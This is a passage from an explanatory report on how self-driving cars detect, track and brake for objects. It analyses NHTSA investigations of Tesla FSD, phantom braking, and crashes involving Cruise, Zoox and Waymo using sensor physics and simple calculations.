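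A chain across a driveway is hard for lidar to detect. If the lidar's layers of measurements are 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring layers are about 7 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres, and a taut chain 3 centimetres thick can lie entirely between them. At least one layer is certain to cross the chain only when it is within about 9 metres, which is roughly the distance a car at 40 km/h needs to stop. Real chains sag, so they cross several layers, but each crossing may return only a few points. Software cannot treat every small group of points as an obstacle, because rain, dust and exhaust fumes produce them too. Gates are hard to detect for a similar reason, since many of the laser pulses pass between the bars and return from the road beyond.

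The pole needs a different explanation because it is thick and upright and crosses many lidar layers. Radar passes through much of the wood, but lidar and cameras should both have detected the pole in time. A software error in interpreting the measurements, or a map that misrepresented the edge of the drivable area, is a more likely cause than a limit of the sensors.

NHTSA had begun investigating Waymo in May 2024 after 22 incident reports, some of them involving "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Waymo said that its safety process had already identified chains and gates as a weakness and that it was working on a fix. It released the update in November 2024 and had installed it on every affected car by late December, so the recall of May 2025 was a legal formality. The number of cars recalled is the number that ran the software. The 16 collisions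 are a better measure of harm, though they don't show how often Waymo's cars came to a chain and stopped for it.

### Glare, fog, dust and darkness

In fog, an object's contrast falls quickly with distance. If *V* is the visibility as meteorologists define it, the fraction of contrast that survives at distance *d* is about *e*^(−3*d*/*V*). In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a car 60 metres away keeps about 17 per cent of its contrast. Lidar is affected more in one respect, because its light has to cross the fog twice, and only about 3 per cent of the light that would return from that car in clear air survives. Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times larger than a typical fog droplet, and pass through fog almost unaffected. Glare from direct sunlight can saturate part of a camera's image, leaving no detail there for the software to recover.

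A camera-based system therefore has to detect when its view has become unreliable. This is difficult because an image of thick dust with no vehicle visible can resemble an image of an empty road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving has software for this, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. Tesla introduced the software in mid-2021, when it began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone.

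NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's FSD software since October 2024. The agency's list of crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust has grown from four to nine, including one that killed a pedestrian in November 2023. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026, reports that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes with the same pattern, and in each of them the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

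Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. There may have been more than nine, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

On the same day in March, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that might be related. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* says this stage is often the last before a recall. NHTSA says it is concerned about both the original degradation software and the updated version. It also wants evidence for Tesla's April 2025 claim that reading "direct photon counts" from the cameras eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026 the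 agency still did not know which cars had the degradation update.

After 20 months, NHTSA still had many unanswered questions. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, it asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, how long it takes to recognise poor visibility, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. The request mostly leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can handle. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*.

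NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to submit several of its answers, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation appears to have still been open in early December 2026. Outsiders have little to judge it by, because nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the case were either fully redacted or requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

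### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar?

Tesla's crashes in poor visibility have revived an argument about which sensors a car needs. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar lowered the system's signal-to-noise ratio, adding more confusion than information. When two sensors disagree, the software has to decide which to trust, and it can choose wrongly.

The best public evidence for this view comes from the crashes of cars that had radar. The Tesla in Culver City and the Ford in Philadelphia both had radar and a camera, but radar had not solved the problem of stationary vehicles. In Philadelphia the radar apparently did detect the stopped car, very late, but the rules for combining the sensors helped to prevent braking, because the camera software had reported no threat. Camera software that recognised the stopped car would probably have helped there. Nobody can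 tell whether it would have helped in Culver City, because the camera's data are missing. Waymo's cars likewise hit chains and gates even though they had lidar and radar as well as cameras.

The main argument for using several kinds of sensor is that cameras, lidar and radar, for physical reasons, fail in different conditions, so one can cover for another. Radar works best on moving vehicles, which a camera can lose in dust or low sun. In cases where Full Self-Driving lost track of a moving vehicle, radar would have had a good chance of tracking it. Adding more sensors of the same kind helps much less, because fog that impairs one camera also impairs a second. Even separate models combined in an ensemble can all miss the same sign.

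This argument is persuasive for fog and glare, but weaker for stopped vehicles approached at high speed, which low-resolution radar has a poor record of detecting. How the software combines the readings also matters. If it requires every sensor to agree, the car loses much of the benefit of having more than one, at least for detecting hazards.

Comparing Waymo's crash record with Tesla's cannot show whether radar helps, because the two companies differ in their software, maps, operating areas and use of human supervision. A fair test would run comparable software on the same roads with and without radar. Tesla came close to creating such a test when it removed radar in 2021, and it may hold the results. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its validation work from before and after the change, specifically in reduced visibility, and for the material behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".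 Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) links the document directly to the decision to remove radar. Playtech is more cautious, noting that the document's contents are not public and that its title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case.

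## Why do cars brake for things that are not there?

Carmakers accept some missed detections to avoid what drivers call phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard on an empty road. The cause is often a phantom detection, but the software can also put a real lorry in the wrong lane or wrongly predict that a cyclist will swerve, and passengers cannot tell which error made the car brake.

### Shadows, signs and echoes

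The software can mistake a flat, dark shape on the road for an upright object when it has only a camera image to go on. A bridge's shadow, for example, has a sharp edge across the lane, much like the bottom of a stopped lorry. Detectors can also mistake a life-size pedestrian on a poster for a person, because they learn mostly from images of real objects.

Radar also measures height coarsely, so it can mistake an overhead sign for an obstacle in the road. At 100 metres, a sign 5 metres above the sensor is less than 3 degrees above straight ahead, and a car coming over the crest of a hill may point directly at it. Small metal objects, such as a drinks can or a joint in a bridge deck, can return a signal that is unusually strong for their size. Radar signals can also bounce off a guard rail on their way back from a lorry. The echo then arrives late and from the wrong direction, and the software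 calculates a second lorry beyond the rail. Shop windows and wet roads can mislead lidar in the same way.

A second kind of sensor exposes many of these errors. Lidar, for example, shows that a shadow has no height. But this helps only if the software can use data from one sensor to reject a false detection from another. If it brakes whenever any sensor detects a hazard, each added sensor causes more false braking.

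### How sure should the car be?

Suppose the software puts the probability of a real hazard ahead at *p*. If the car brakes and the road is clear, the needless stop costs *F*. If it drives on and the hazard is real, the crash costs *M*. Braking therefore has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and driving on has an expected cost of *pM*. The car should brake when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

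*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, braking is worthwhile once the probability of a real hazard reaches 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A car that braked at exactly that probability would stop needlessly 1,000 times for every real hazard.

Many carmakers look far too reluctant to brake by this standard because it leaves out the driver. In the invented radar example earlier, the car braked unnecessarily 100 times for each real emergency, so each alarm had about a 1 per cent chance of being real, ten times the threshold. But if an attentive human would brake in time in 95 per cent of real emergencies, the expected harm from ignoring an alarm falls to a twentieth, and the threshold rises to about 2 per cent. The same alarm then justifies braking in a driverless taxi but not in a car with driver assistance whose driver is watching the road.

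The expected harm from a needless stop also varies from moment to moment, and is almost nothing on an empty street. With a motorcycle close behind, it might be a tenth of the harm from the crash that braking is meant to prevent, and the threshold for braking would then be about a 9 per cent chance that the obstacle is real. Slowing gently does less harm than braking hard, so a car can reasonably slow down on evidence too weak to justify an emergency stop.

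The formula also assumes that *p* is accurate and that braking would prevent the crash. Estimating *p* accurately is difficult because the system has to distinguish a 0.1 per cent chance from a 0.01 per cent chance, and it has few real hazards to check such small probabilities against.

### False alarms at ten frames a second

A detector that checks ten frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. Even if it raises only one false alarm per 10,000 frames, it produces 3.6 false alarms an hour.

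Braking only when several frames in a row agree may not prevent most false alarms, because errors tend to persist from one frame to the next. A shadow that looks like a lorry in one frame will look much the same a tenth of a second later. If each frame's errors were independent, two frames would agree on a false alarm only once in 100 million pairs. But suppose that after one false frame, the next is also false 90 per cent of the time. The same 3.6 false frames an hour then arrive in runs that average ten frames, and most runs are long enough to satisfy the rule.

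| Frames that must agree | Needless stops if errors are independent | Needless stops if errors persist | Extra distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 an hour | One every 2.8 hours | None |
| 2 | One every 2,800 hours | One every 3.1 hours | 3 m |
| 3 | One every 28 million hours | One every 3.4 hours | 6 m |

When errors persist from frame to frame, cutting needless stops to a tenth would mean waiting 22 extra frames, during which a car at motorway speed travels 66 metres. Uber suppressed braking for one second, an extreme version of this trade-off that used up the distance the car needed to stop.

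Real errors probably fall between the two columns, but persistence is clearly a problem. Automotive Fleet reported in 2022 that Teslas often braked repeatedly without cause in a single drive, which suggests that something about the road or the light triggered the error each time.

### The driver behind

A needless stop is dangerous mainly because the driver behind can't see a reason to expect it. If that driver brakes exactly as the car in front does, but 1.5 seconds later, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. When the front car slows by 20 mph (8.9 m/s), the gap shrinks by about 13 metres, which is well within a two-second gap at motorway speed. When the front car brakes to a stop from 25 mph in town, the gap shrinks by 17 metres, and many drivers follow more closely than that.

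In November 2022 a Tesla Model S slowed in a tunnel on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and started a pile-up. Nine people needed medical attention, according to TTD's *Sample of Incidents Involving Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2023), a list from a transport union group. According to the police report, which The Autopian reproduces, the driver said Full Self-Driving was on and the car changed lanes and slowed "unaccountably" from between 50 and 55 mph to 20. By the same calculation, the car behind would lose 20 metres or more of its following distance. The lane change may also have left the next driver with a short gap. The Autopian treats phantom braking as a possible explanation, but the driver's statement alone does not prove it.

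### The Tesla inquiry

NHTSA opened an investigation of the 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y in February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. It closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. By then it had 1,182 complaints and 25,731 reports from Tesla. Without duplicates, these covered 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the closing document, describes a consistent pattern. A car using Tesla's driver assistance at highway speed would lose 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. NHTSA identified no collisions. (The Bay Bridge car was a different model.)

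The agency closed the case because of this "low demonstrated hazard", noting that the slowing had not reduced the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a crash. That fits the arithmetic for a partial loss of speed, but the outcome also depended on drivers overriding the braking quickly and following traffic leaving enough room. NHTSA said that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

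Tesla released two updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking. Complaints eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but complaint counts are a poor measure of how often cars brake. NHTSA found that complaints rose with publicity, including news of the investigation, and owners may stop reporting a problem they have got used to.

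NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Radar is a well-known source of false detections, so removing it should have eliminated some of them. The timing suggests that the camera software either produced false detections of its own or lost a useful check on them, but NHTSA did not name a cause.

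### Zoox braked for real people

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had two crashes within five days in April 2024, both in test cars with a safety driver aboard. The first was in Las Vegas, where the car braked hard for a cyclist beside it and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) describes the trigger as a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk when the car's light has just turned green. The second was in San Francisco, where a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly and crossed behind the car from left to right. According to Zoox, the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard", and the motorcyclist ran into the car.

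The cyclist and the motorcyclist were real, not phantom objects in the scene model, but the software wrongly predicted what would happen. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), the car braked in both crashes for someone who was not ahead of it. Braking is an especially poor response to a vehicle approaching from behind because it makes a collision more likely.

NHTSA later identified four collisions to which Zoox's braking had contributed, three of them with injuries. Zoox told the agency that it considered neither problem a defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was small. It still filed a recall of the software on 258 vehicles in March 2025, after updating them all. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the case on 31 March, citing the recall and data from Zoox that showed the update had resolved the problem. Zoox reported no repeat of either problem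 after 28 April 2024, but temporary restrictions were in force for the first few months, so that part of the record provides little evidence about the new software.

### Did phantoms cause half of California's crashes?

The largest claim about phantom braking comes from Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA. Cummings and Bauchwitz, in *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, a paper published in late 2024, combined crash reports and mileage from several state and federal sources to study Cruise, Waymo and Zoox in California. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) gives the main results for more than 200 crashes over two years:

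- Another vehicle struck the self-driving car from behind in nearly half of the crashes, about twice the share among human drivers.
- About half involved the car detecting an object that did not exist.
- In 10 per cent, the car failed to detect a real object.
- Unexpected actions by other road users caused nearly a third.

The study also estimated about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles for Waymo and up to 3,000 for Cruise and 4,000 for Zoox, compared with 224 for ordinary drivers and nearly 1,400 for rideshare drivers. Land Line cautions that these differences are not statistically significant, and Cummings focused on causes instead.

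The shares for phantom objects, missed objects and unexpected actions already add up to more than 90 per cent, so the half that Cummings attributes to phantoms and the half struck from behind must be largely the same crashes. Her slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, also suggest this overlap, because they list "struck-from-behind" as a separate category beside perception, planning and unexpected actions by others. In *Missy Cummings*, a Center for Auto Safety podcast interview, the center's executive director, Michael Brooks, reasoned that cars struck from behind were probably stopping for things that were not there, and Cummings agreed.

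That inference is weak, because drivers also run into cars that have stopped for good reason. Koopman's blog, Safe Autonomy, lists a crash in which another vehicle hit a Cruise car that had stopped for a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The companies blame "inattentive following" by the driver behind. Cummings replies that even a good driver cannot always leave enough room for a car that stops suddenly for no reason. In an earlier IEEE Spectrum essay, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she wrote that self-driving cars appear to have rear-end collisions at roughly twice the rate of human drivers.

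Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide the best test of that comparison in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study. They read the reports of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that only 22 per cent were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. Companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave many small bumps unreported, so raw counts make self-driving cars look worse. The study then compared the more serious crashes over 50 million driverless Waymo miles with police-reported crashes in the same areas.

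Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times in two-vehicle crashes, a rate per mile 40 per cent lower than for human drivers. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher, so the true rate could be about the same as for humans but is unlikely to be twice as high. Such crashes still make up 20 per cent of Waymo's total, compared with 11 per cent of the human total, because Waymo's cars have so few crashes of other kinds. The high share of hits from behind that Cummings found is therefore not evidence of phantom braking by itself.

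Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, used a language model to sort 970 California reports and found that the largest group, 27 per cent, were rear-end crashes into a stopped self-driving car. That group would include any car that had just stopped for a shadow, so the reason for the stop matters. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of those 48 crashes and moving in 13. Needless braking could explain some of the 13 but is unlikely to explain the 24.

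This evidence is mostly about Waymo. It does not rule out a problem at Cruise or Zoox, which did not publish the mileage needed for the same comparison, and Zoox's recall confirms that needless braking contributes to crashes. Half is almost certainly too high a share for phantom objects, but the public reports don't support a better estimate, because they rarely include what the software detected and nearly all of them contain redactions. NHTSA did ask Zoox for the right data, including how many times its cars braked harder than 0.4 g and, for each relevant crash, video and the paths the software had predicted. Outsiders would need the same data from Waymo and Cruise to distinguish stops for phantom objects from stops for red lights.

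## What does the car assume about things it can no longer see?

When a lorry pulls up between a self-driving car and a cyclist, the car's sensors can no longer detect her. The car's model of the scene therefore has to include road users that are hidden from its sensors. If the software removes the cyclist from the model too soon, the car may drive into her when she reappears. If it keeps her there too long, or in the wrong place, the car may brake for someone who is not there.

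### How a tracker fills the gap

Most trackers use some version of the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 that repeats two steps. The prediction step moves the object's estimated position forward from its last known position at its last known speed. The correction step shifts that estimate towards each new measurement. While the object is hidden, there are no new measurements, so the tracker can only keep predicting, and the uncertainty in its estimate should grow.

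Suppose the cyclist was riding at 5 metres per second when the lorry hid her. The tracker had her position to within 0.1 metres and her speed to within 2 metres per second, where both figures are standard deviations, a measure of the typical error. After *t* seconds out of sight, the uncertainty in her position is

σ(*t*) = √(0.1² + (2*t*)²).

After two seconds, her estimated position could be off by about 4 metres. The tracker's best estimate is that she has moved 10 metres, but she could easily have moved 6 or 14. Trackers usually add a further allowance in case she changed speed. If she had braked at 2 m/s² from the moment she disappeared, for example, she would have covered only 6 metres.

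Now suppose she reappears at 6 metres and the lidar measures her position to within 0.1 metres. The tracker moves its estimate towards the measurement by a fraction

*K* = σ²(prediction) / (σ²(prediction) + σ²(measurement)).

With a prediction uncertainty of 4 metres, *K* is 0.999, and the estimate jumps almost exactly to where she is. If the software had wrongly left the uncertainty at 0.1 metres while she was hidden, *K* would be 0.5, and the tracker would place her at 8 metres, 2 metres from her true position.

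Worse, the overconfident tracker could discard a correct measurement of the cyclist when she is in plain view. Many trackers discard any measurement more than about three standard deviations from the prediction, because it probably belongs to another object. The cyclist is 4 metres from her predicted position, which is one standard deviation for the tracker that accounted for its uncertainty and 28 for the one that did not.

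A tracker also has to decide when to drop an object. Failing to detect the cyclist is good evidence that she has gone only if the sensors have a clear view of where she should be. At ten scans a second, a tracker that deletes anything it misses in five scans in a row, even when its view is blocked, would delete her after half a second behind the lorry. A tracker that never deletes anything would fill the scene model with road users who left long ago.

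### The front half of a bus

On 23 March 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 3 April, the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop in front of the car. The bus then moved into the car's lane, and its rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car started braking too late.

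The bus's rear section was right in front of the car, and its slowing was strong evidence that the front section was slowing too, because the two cannot move apart. Cruise's software instead let its guess about the hidden front section override the visible behaviour of the rear. Such an error grows quickly. If a bus brakes from 8 m/s at 2 m/s², it stops after four seconds and 16 metres. Software that assumed a constant speed would predict that it had travelled 32 metres by then, and so would overestimate the clear road ahead by 16 metres.

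Missy Cummings gives a different account in her IEEE Spectrum essay. She writes that Cruise blamed a model that had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus, and that the model rejected lidar data that had correctly detected the rear. She uses the crash to illustrate model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, for instance when a fleet moves to a city with different buses.

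The filing is the better evidence on the cause, because it sets out the exact sequence that triggered the error. The software had to detect both sections of the bus before one disappeared, so it probably did not mistake the bus for an ordinary one. Drift is also an unlikely cause, because Cruise traced the error to software released on 12 January, only ten weeks before the crash. But Cummings may well be right about the lidar. It almost certainly detected the back of a bus directly ahead, so the software probably discarded those measurements or gave them too little weight, like the overconfident tracker.

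Cruise updated all its cars two days after the crash, and the recall covered 300 of its driving systems. The company reported no other collisions from the same cause.

### The pedestrian Cruise's software lost

Six months later, another Cruise car made the opposite mistake when it stopped tracking a woman after more than half a minute. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events of 2 October 2023 from a law firm's report for Cruise and the technical analysis published with it. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present the company in the best possible light.

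At about 9:30 that evening, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from impact | The woman | The Cruise car |
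|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Enters the crosswalk | About 5.5 mph, accelerating |
| −5.3 | Leaves the car's lane | About 13.5 mph, accelerating |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's could meet | Software does not consider a collision between them |
| −4.7 | Stops in the Nissan's lane | Moves slightly to the right within its lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph; a camera records the collision |
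| −2.0 | In or near the Nissan's lane | Software drops its track of her |
| −0.78 | Enters the car's lane, 6.6 m ahead | 18.4 mph, not braking |
| −0.25 | In the car's lane | Software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | Under the car | Stops |
| +1.83 | Under the car | Starts to pull over, dragging her |
| +8.8 | Under the car | Stops for good |

Almost five seconds before the impact, the software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it never checked the two against each other. Such a check takes little computation, since even 50 nearby road users make only 1,225 pairs to compare. Deciding how to respond to the result is harder, because nobody can forecast where a person will land after a car hits her.

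Slowing down would have worked for most of the possibilities. Based on the logged speeds, when the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car was roughly 23 metres from the point where it later hit her. It could have stopped in about 10 metres with gentle braking of 3 m/s². Instead it held its speed for about a second and then accelerated slightly.

Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an event "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman points out that, according to the technical analysis, at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. The analysis also listed the software's failure to anticipate that the woman might re-enter the lane as a contributing factor. Koopman's argument is stronger, because the software only had to treat a person a few feet away, in the path of a moving car, as a reason to slow down. It did not have to predict that she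 would cross from one lane to another.

It is not clear why the tracker lost her. The technical analysis found no hardware or software fault, which makes this another functional insufficiency. One plausible reason is that her motion changed too abruptly. She had been moving at 2.6 mph, and if the Nissan carried her along at about 20 mph, a tracker predicting her position from her walking pace would have been wrong by about 4 metres after half a second. The software still occasionally classified her as a pedestrian until 0.3 seconds before the impact, but those detections did not restore a stable track. Uber's software at Tempe had discarded a pedestrian's movement history but kept tracking the object, whereas Cruise's software lost track of the person as well.

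The car eventually braked because it detected "occupied space" directly ahead, regardless of what occupied it. This backup is sensible because it works even when tracking and classification have failed, but here it came too late. According to the technical analysis, the car would have avoided the woman completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It issued the command half a second later and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

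### Why the car moved again

The car's left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car then stopped for about a twentieth of a second with her underneath.

Cruise had designed the car to stay where it was after some types of collision and to pull out of traffic after others to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stop that should reduce the chance of another crash. The woman was low down and very close, where the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view. The software classified the impact as a side collision, and the car began to pull over. A map error also contributed.

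The car dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped because her body's resistance made a wheel spin until the software detected that the car was not moving properly. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving.

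The software could have avoided this without a good view under the car. It had tracked a pedestrian until two seconds before the car hit something the software treated as a possible person, and it had no evidence that she had moved away. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. Waiting would block more lanes, which Cruise had already been heavily criticized for, but the car would only need to wait long enough for somebody to look at the video.

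Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of 2 November covered 950 driving systems. Cruise updated the collision detection software and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed still. The filing mentions no change to how the software tracked people or compared predicted paths, so the recall addressed the dragging but not the causes of the first impact. Cruise also wrote that the car "braked aggressively" before the collision, but on Koopman's timeline nearly all of the braking came afterwards.

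Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be 2 to 20 such collisions over 200 million miles, about the distance that Waymo's cars have now driven. The range is wide because Cruise had only one real case and had to estimate the rate from past driving data and simulations.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging when they met on 3 October. By Koopman's account, more than 100 people at Cruise knew about it by the time of such meetings. The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, including the chief executive, and the company then cut its workforce by 24 per cent. Koopman thinks that the lack of disclosure, more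 than the crash, forced the shutdown. By July 2026, Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) was calling Cruise's robotaxi service "now-defunct".

### An officer behind the traffic

Sometimes the software has to remember an instruction. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car reached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the incident from Waymo's recall filing 26E087. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

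An officer standing in an intersection barely moves, so she is one of the easiest objects to track while hidden from view, whereas a hidden cyclist's position becomes less certain every second. Her instruction is even easier to predict, because a signal to stop should hold until she gives a different one or has clearly left, no matter how many cars drive past her. AutoSpies concludes that the car "apparently forgot" the order. That is a reasonable reading, but the software might instead have kept the officer in its scene model and given a clear intersection priority over her signal.

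The other vehicle was also hidden from the car, but the officer may well have been able to see it. People direct traffic by hand partly because they have a better view of an intersection than the waiting drivers. A stop signal is therefore evidence about what is behind the obstruction, but the car moved off as if it had no such evidence.

A car can also hold on to an instruction for too long. If it keeps waiting for an officer who has gone home, it will block the road. Many stranded Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. But a needless wait at an intersection is usually much less harmful than a collision, and remote staff can end it.

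Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, more than four months after the crash, and completed it on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It filed the recall on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo has said publicly only that the recall will "strengthen" how its cars handle intersections with manual traffic control, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software now remembers a signal for longer or has become more cautious in some other way.

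### A child the car had not yet seen

A tracker cannot predict where someone is if the sensors have never detected them, because it has no last position to start from. The car can prepare for such a person by assuming a pedestrian is at the edge of each hidden area and choosing a speed that allows for them stepping out.

If cars always drove slowly enough to stop for anyone who might emerge from a hidden spot, traffic would come almost to a halt. Suppose a car passes a line of stopped vehicles with 1 metre to spare, and a child runs out from between them at 3 metres per second. She would be in front of the car a third of a second after coming into view. If the car took 0.2 seconds to respond and then braked at 8 m/s², it could stop in time only from about 1 metre per second, which is slower than walking pace. No human drives like that, so the car has to judge how likely it is that a child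 is hidden there. It should rate the chance far higher outside a school at the start of the day than on the same street at midnight.

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from the school and the car and gives the best account so far. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one on the side away from the Waymo, walked towards the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the large Chevrolet SUV ahead. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. NHTSA, which opened its own investigation five days after the crash,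 had earlier given a less detailed account, in which she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV.

According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her. Waymo says its peer-reviewed model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The comparison does not seem to assume an unusually slow human, since with braking at 8 m/s², responding only about a quarter of a second later than the car would raise the impact speed from 6 mph to 14 mph.

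However, the model starts from the moment the girl appeared, with both drivers already doing 17 mph, so it doesn't address whether the car should have been going more slowly. Over a fixed distance, constant braking takes the same amount off the square of the speed, whatever the starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes off 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. If the car had started braking at the same point from just under 16 mph, it would therefore have stopped before reaching her. The girl had also crossed most of the car's width before it hit her, so a lower speed might have given her time to get clear. This calculation is only a rough estimate, because the published speeds are rounded and the timing would have changed too.

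The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments earlier. It may have been, but ordinary acceleration could also have taken it from 15 to 17 mph over those 40 feet, which a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. Riggs, a University of San Francisco researcher whom KQED interviewed, said that Waymo's cars keep to the limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision. Even so, a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time is a clear warning that a child may step out, and a legal speed can still be too fast in that situation.

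Unlike the Cruise car, the Waymo car stopped after the impact and stayed where it was while a remote assistance worker in Michigan called the emergency services. It moved to the kerb only after the worker sent directions.

NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools and whether they obey posted speed limits there. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March 2026, and neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion by late November.

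## How do cars predict what other road users will do, and how do the predictions fail?

The girl in Santa Monica was hard to plan for because she was hidden until the last moment. Prediction also fails for road users in full view, because their next move depends on their intentions, which no sensor can measure. Uber's software in Tempe estimated those intentions from an object's class. Current systems mostly use a forecaster, a neural network that learns from recorded traffic how road users tend to move.

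### Learning from recordings

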